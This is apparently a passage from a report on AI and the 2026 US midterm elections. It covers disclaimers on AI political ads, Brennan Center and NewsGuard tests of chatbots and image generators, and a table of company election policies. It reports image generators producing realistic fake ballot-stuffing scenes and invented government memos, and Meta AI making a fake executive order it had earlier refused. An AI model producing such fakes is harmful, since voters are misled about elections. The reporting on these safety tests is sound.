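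The drawback of a specific notice is that somebody has to check which parts of the ad are genuine. A platform can add a plain AI notice automatically, but not a specific one, and a state that dictated the wording would come close to ruling on political truth. A workable compromise is to require a notice only when realistic footage shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Most state disclosure laws have roughly this scope. Putting notices on every ad with an AI-drawn background would make viewers doubt accurate ads or teach them to ignore the notices.

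If a disclaimer makes an ad less persuasive, the sponsor has a reason to make it small or leave it out. This may be part of why most AI ads in the midterms had no disclaimer.

### What AI models refuse to do

The Brennan Center's most encouraging results were for text. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting to six chatbots, which Bode and Groome list as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity's Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. All six disputed every claim, even after repeated challenges. Similarly, in the ten-state audit by De la Fuente and colleagues, no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

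The details were less reliable, and half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig a result, but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Many of the broken links led to government pages, some of which the Trump administration had taken down. A voter who notices such a mistake may also doubt the parts of the answer that are correct.

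Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false images. These showed a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden said that the writing in such images, which might have revealed them as fake a couple of years earlier, was now very convincing.

Pictures are harder for companies to judge than claims. A chatbot can check a claim of mass fraud against court rulings and audits, but a picture of someone at a drop box becomes false only when somebody presents it as evidence. A teacher or a newspaper might want the same picture for an honest purpose. That doesn't excuse producing the memo, since few honest users need a realistic government document with invented findings.

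The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the only one of the companies behind the six generators to have made real safety improvements. ChatGPT consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally produced realistic fakes.

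Two others had become worse. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. They should still carry Google's invisible SynthID watermark, so software can identify them, but someone scrolling past one no longer gets a warning. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

OpenAI's improvement may not extend to pictures of candidates. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published six days after the Brennan Center's results, reports that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings can be right, because the Brennan Center's requests were about election fraud.

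Even if AI companies blocked every request for a deceptive fake, a forger could still run an open model on a private computer. Blocking requests would still stop some people, because the popular products are easier to use. Jonathan Rinaldi, the Queens candidate, allegedly used Gemini and Sora for some of his fakes. Someone blocked from using those products might find another tool, but might also give up or produce something less convincing.

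### The Munich pledge and the policies of 2026

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They said they would try to stop their models from producing it, develop watermarks and provenance data, look for deceptive content on their platforms and tell the public what they were doing. The pledge was voluntary and covered only 2024, so it did not commit companies to continuing these efforts in 2026.

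Bernard compared the companies' policies in June 2026, five months before the midterms:

| Company | Signed in 2024 | Main election policies in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Marks its media with SynthID and C2PA data; bans mass-produced campaign messages; accepts no political ads |
| Google | Yes | Marks its AI media with SynthID, which Gemini can read; doesn't describe what its generators refuse to make |
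| Anthropic | Yes | Makes no images, video or audio; bans deceptive election uses and tests Claude's compliance |
| Meta | Yes | Labels AI content in ads and posts; gives no information about safeguards in Meta AI |
| Microsoft | Yes | No apparent update since the previous election |
| xAI | No, though X did | No clear election policy |

The companies have made the most progress on marking AI-generated content. Google's watermark now appears in a competitor's products, and California law now requires part of what the companies promised. The companies have also put more effort into voting information. OpenAI and Anthropic both use material from the non-profit Democracy Works, and Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* reports that OpenAI arranged for the Associated Press to supply live vote counts.

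Progress on preventing fakes has been much weaker. The two companies whose image generators got worse between the spring and October, Google and Meta, did not say in their election statements what those generators would refuse. Grok's replies to the Brennan Center included a statement that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. OpenAI, the one company that improved, published the most detailed plan, which CyberScoop describes as building on the 2024 commitments. These are too few companies to show that publishing a policy leads to better safeguards, but outsiders can test whether a company follows a policy it has published.

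The companies have also become less open as a group. Norden told Hendrix in August that the pledge's website seemed to be gone and that he had seen no recent reports on the signatories' progress. He thinks the companies are no longer held to account because the political climate has changed. Bernard says they also face pressure from critics on the right, who accuse AI companies of bias against conservatives and can treat almost any election safeguard as another example. California's law doesn't require a model to refuse a request for a fake, so for most election images, each company still decides whether its model will refuse.
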